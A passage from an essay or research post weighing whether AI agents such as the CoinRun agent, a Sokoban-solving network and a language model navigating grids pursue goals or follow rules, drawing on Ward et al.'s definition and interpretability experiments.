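The last experiment is close to a definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024). Roughly, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action guaranteed the same outcome. A mouse that wants cheese, and can see that cheese will arrive wherever it goes, has no more reason to go left than right, but a machine with the rule "if the cheese is on the left, go left" will still go left. Like MEG, the definition can be applied to behaviour without looking inside the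 system, so a positive result would not show what kind of state is responsible.

The CoinRun agent does badly on these tests if its goal is supposed to be the coin, since it jumped against a wall with the coin behind it. "Move right" explains its behaviour as a rule at least as well as it does as a goal. The planned rhymes pass a simple form of the second test, because changing the state for the last word changed the words leading up to it. But a rule such as "write words that often come before the active ending" could produce this without the model comparing different ways of reaching the ending.

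The case for goals is strongest for the Sokoban network. When researchers change its internal route, its behaviour changes to match. It also benefits from extra time, and its plans develop like a search. The third experiment would add a good deal of evidence, because only a system that uses predicted consequences should change its choice when those predictions change. The experiment is hard to run because researchers have to find where the network stores the prediction, then alter that prediction without altering the plan.

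*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal with the best possible policies, and also analyses the model's internal representations. The model's performance depended on how hard the grid was, but held up when the grid changed without becoming harder or easier. This is evidence against the model having memorised routes, which should fail on unfamiliar grids even if those grids are no harder. But general rules for moving around obstacles would explain the result as well as a goal of the model's own would.

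The two explanations also become harder to separate as the rules improve. If a set of rules takes account of the end to be reached, the obstacles and the likely results of each action, and switches routes when those results change, a realist has little reason to keep calling it *merely* a set of rules. The Sokoban network may meet part of this description. It could search for a route to the targets without having a state that represents solving the puzzle, just as the CoinRun agent could reach thousands of coins without having a state that represents a coin.
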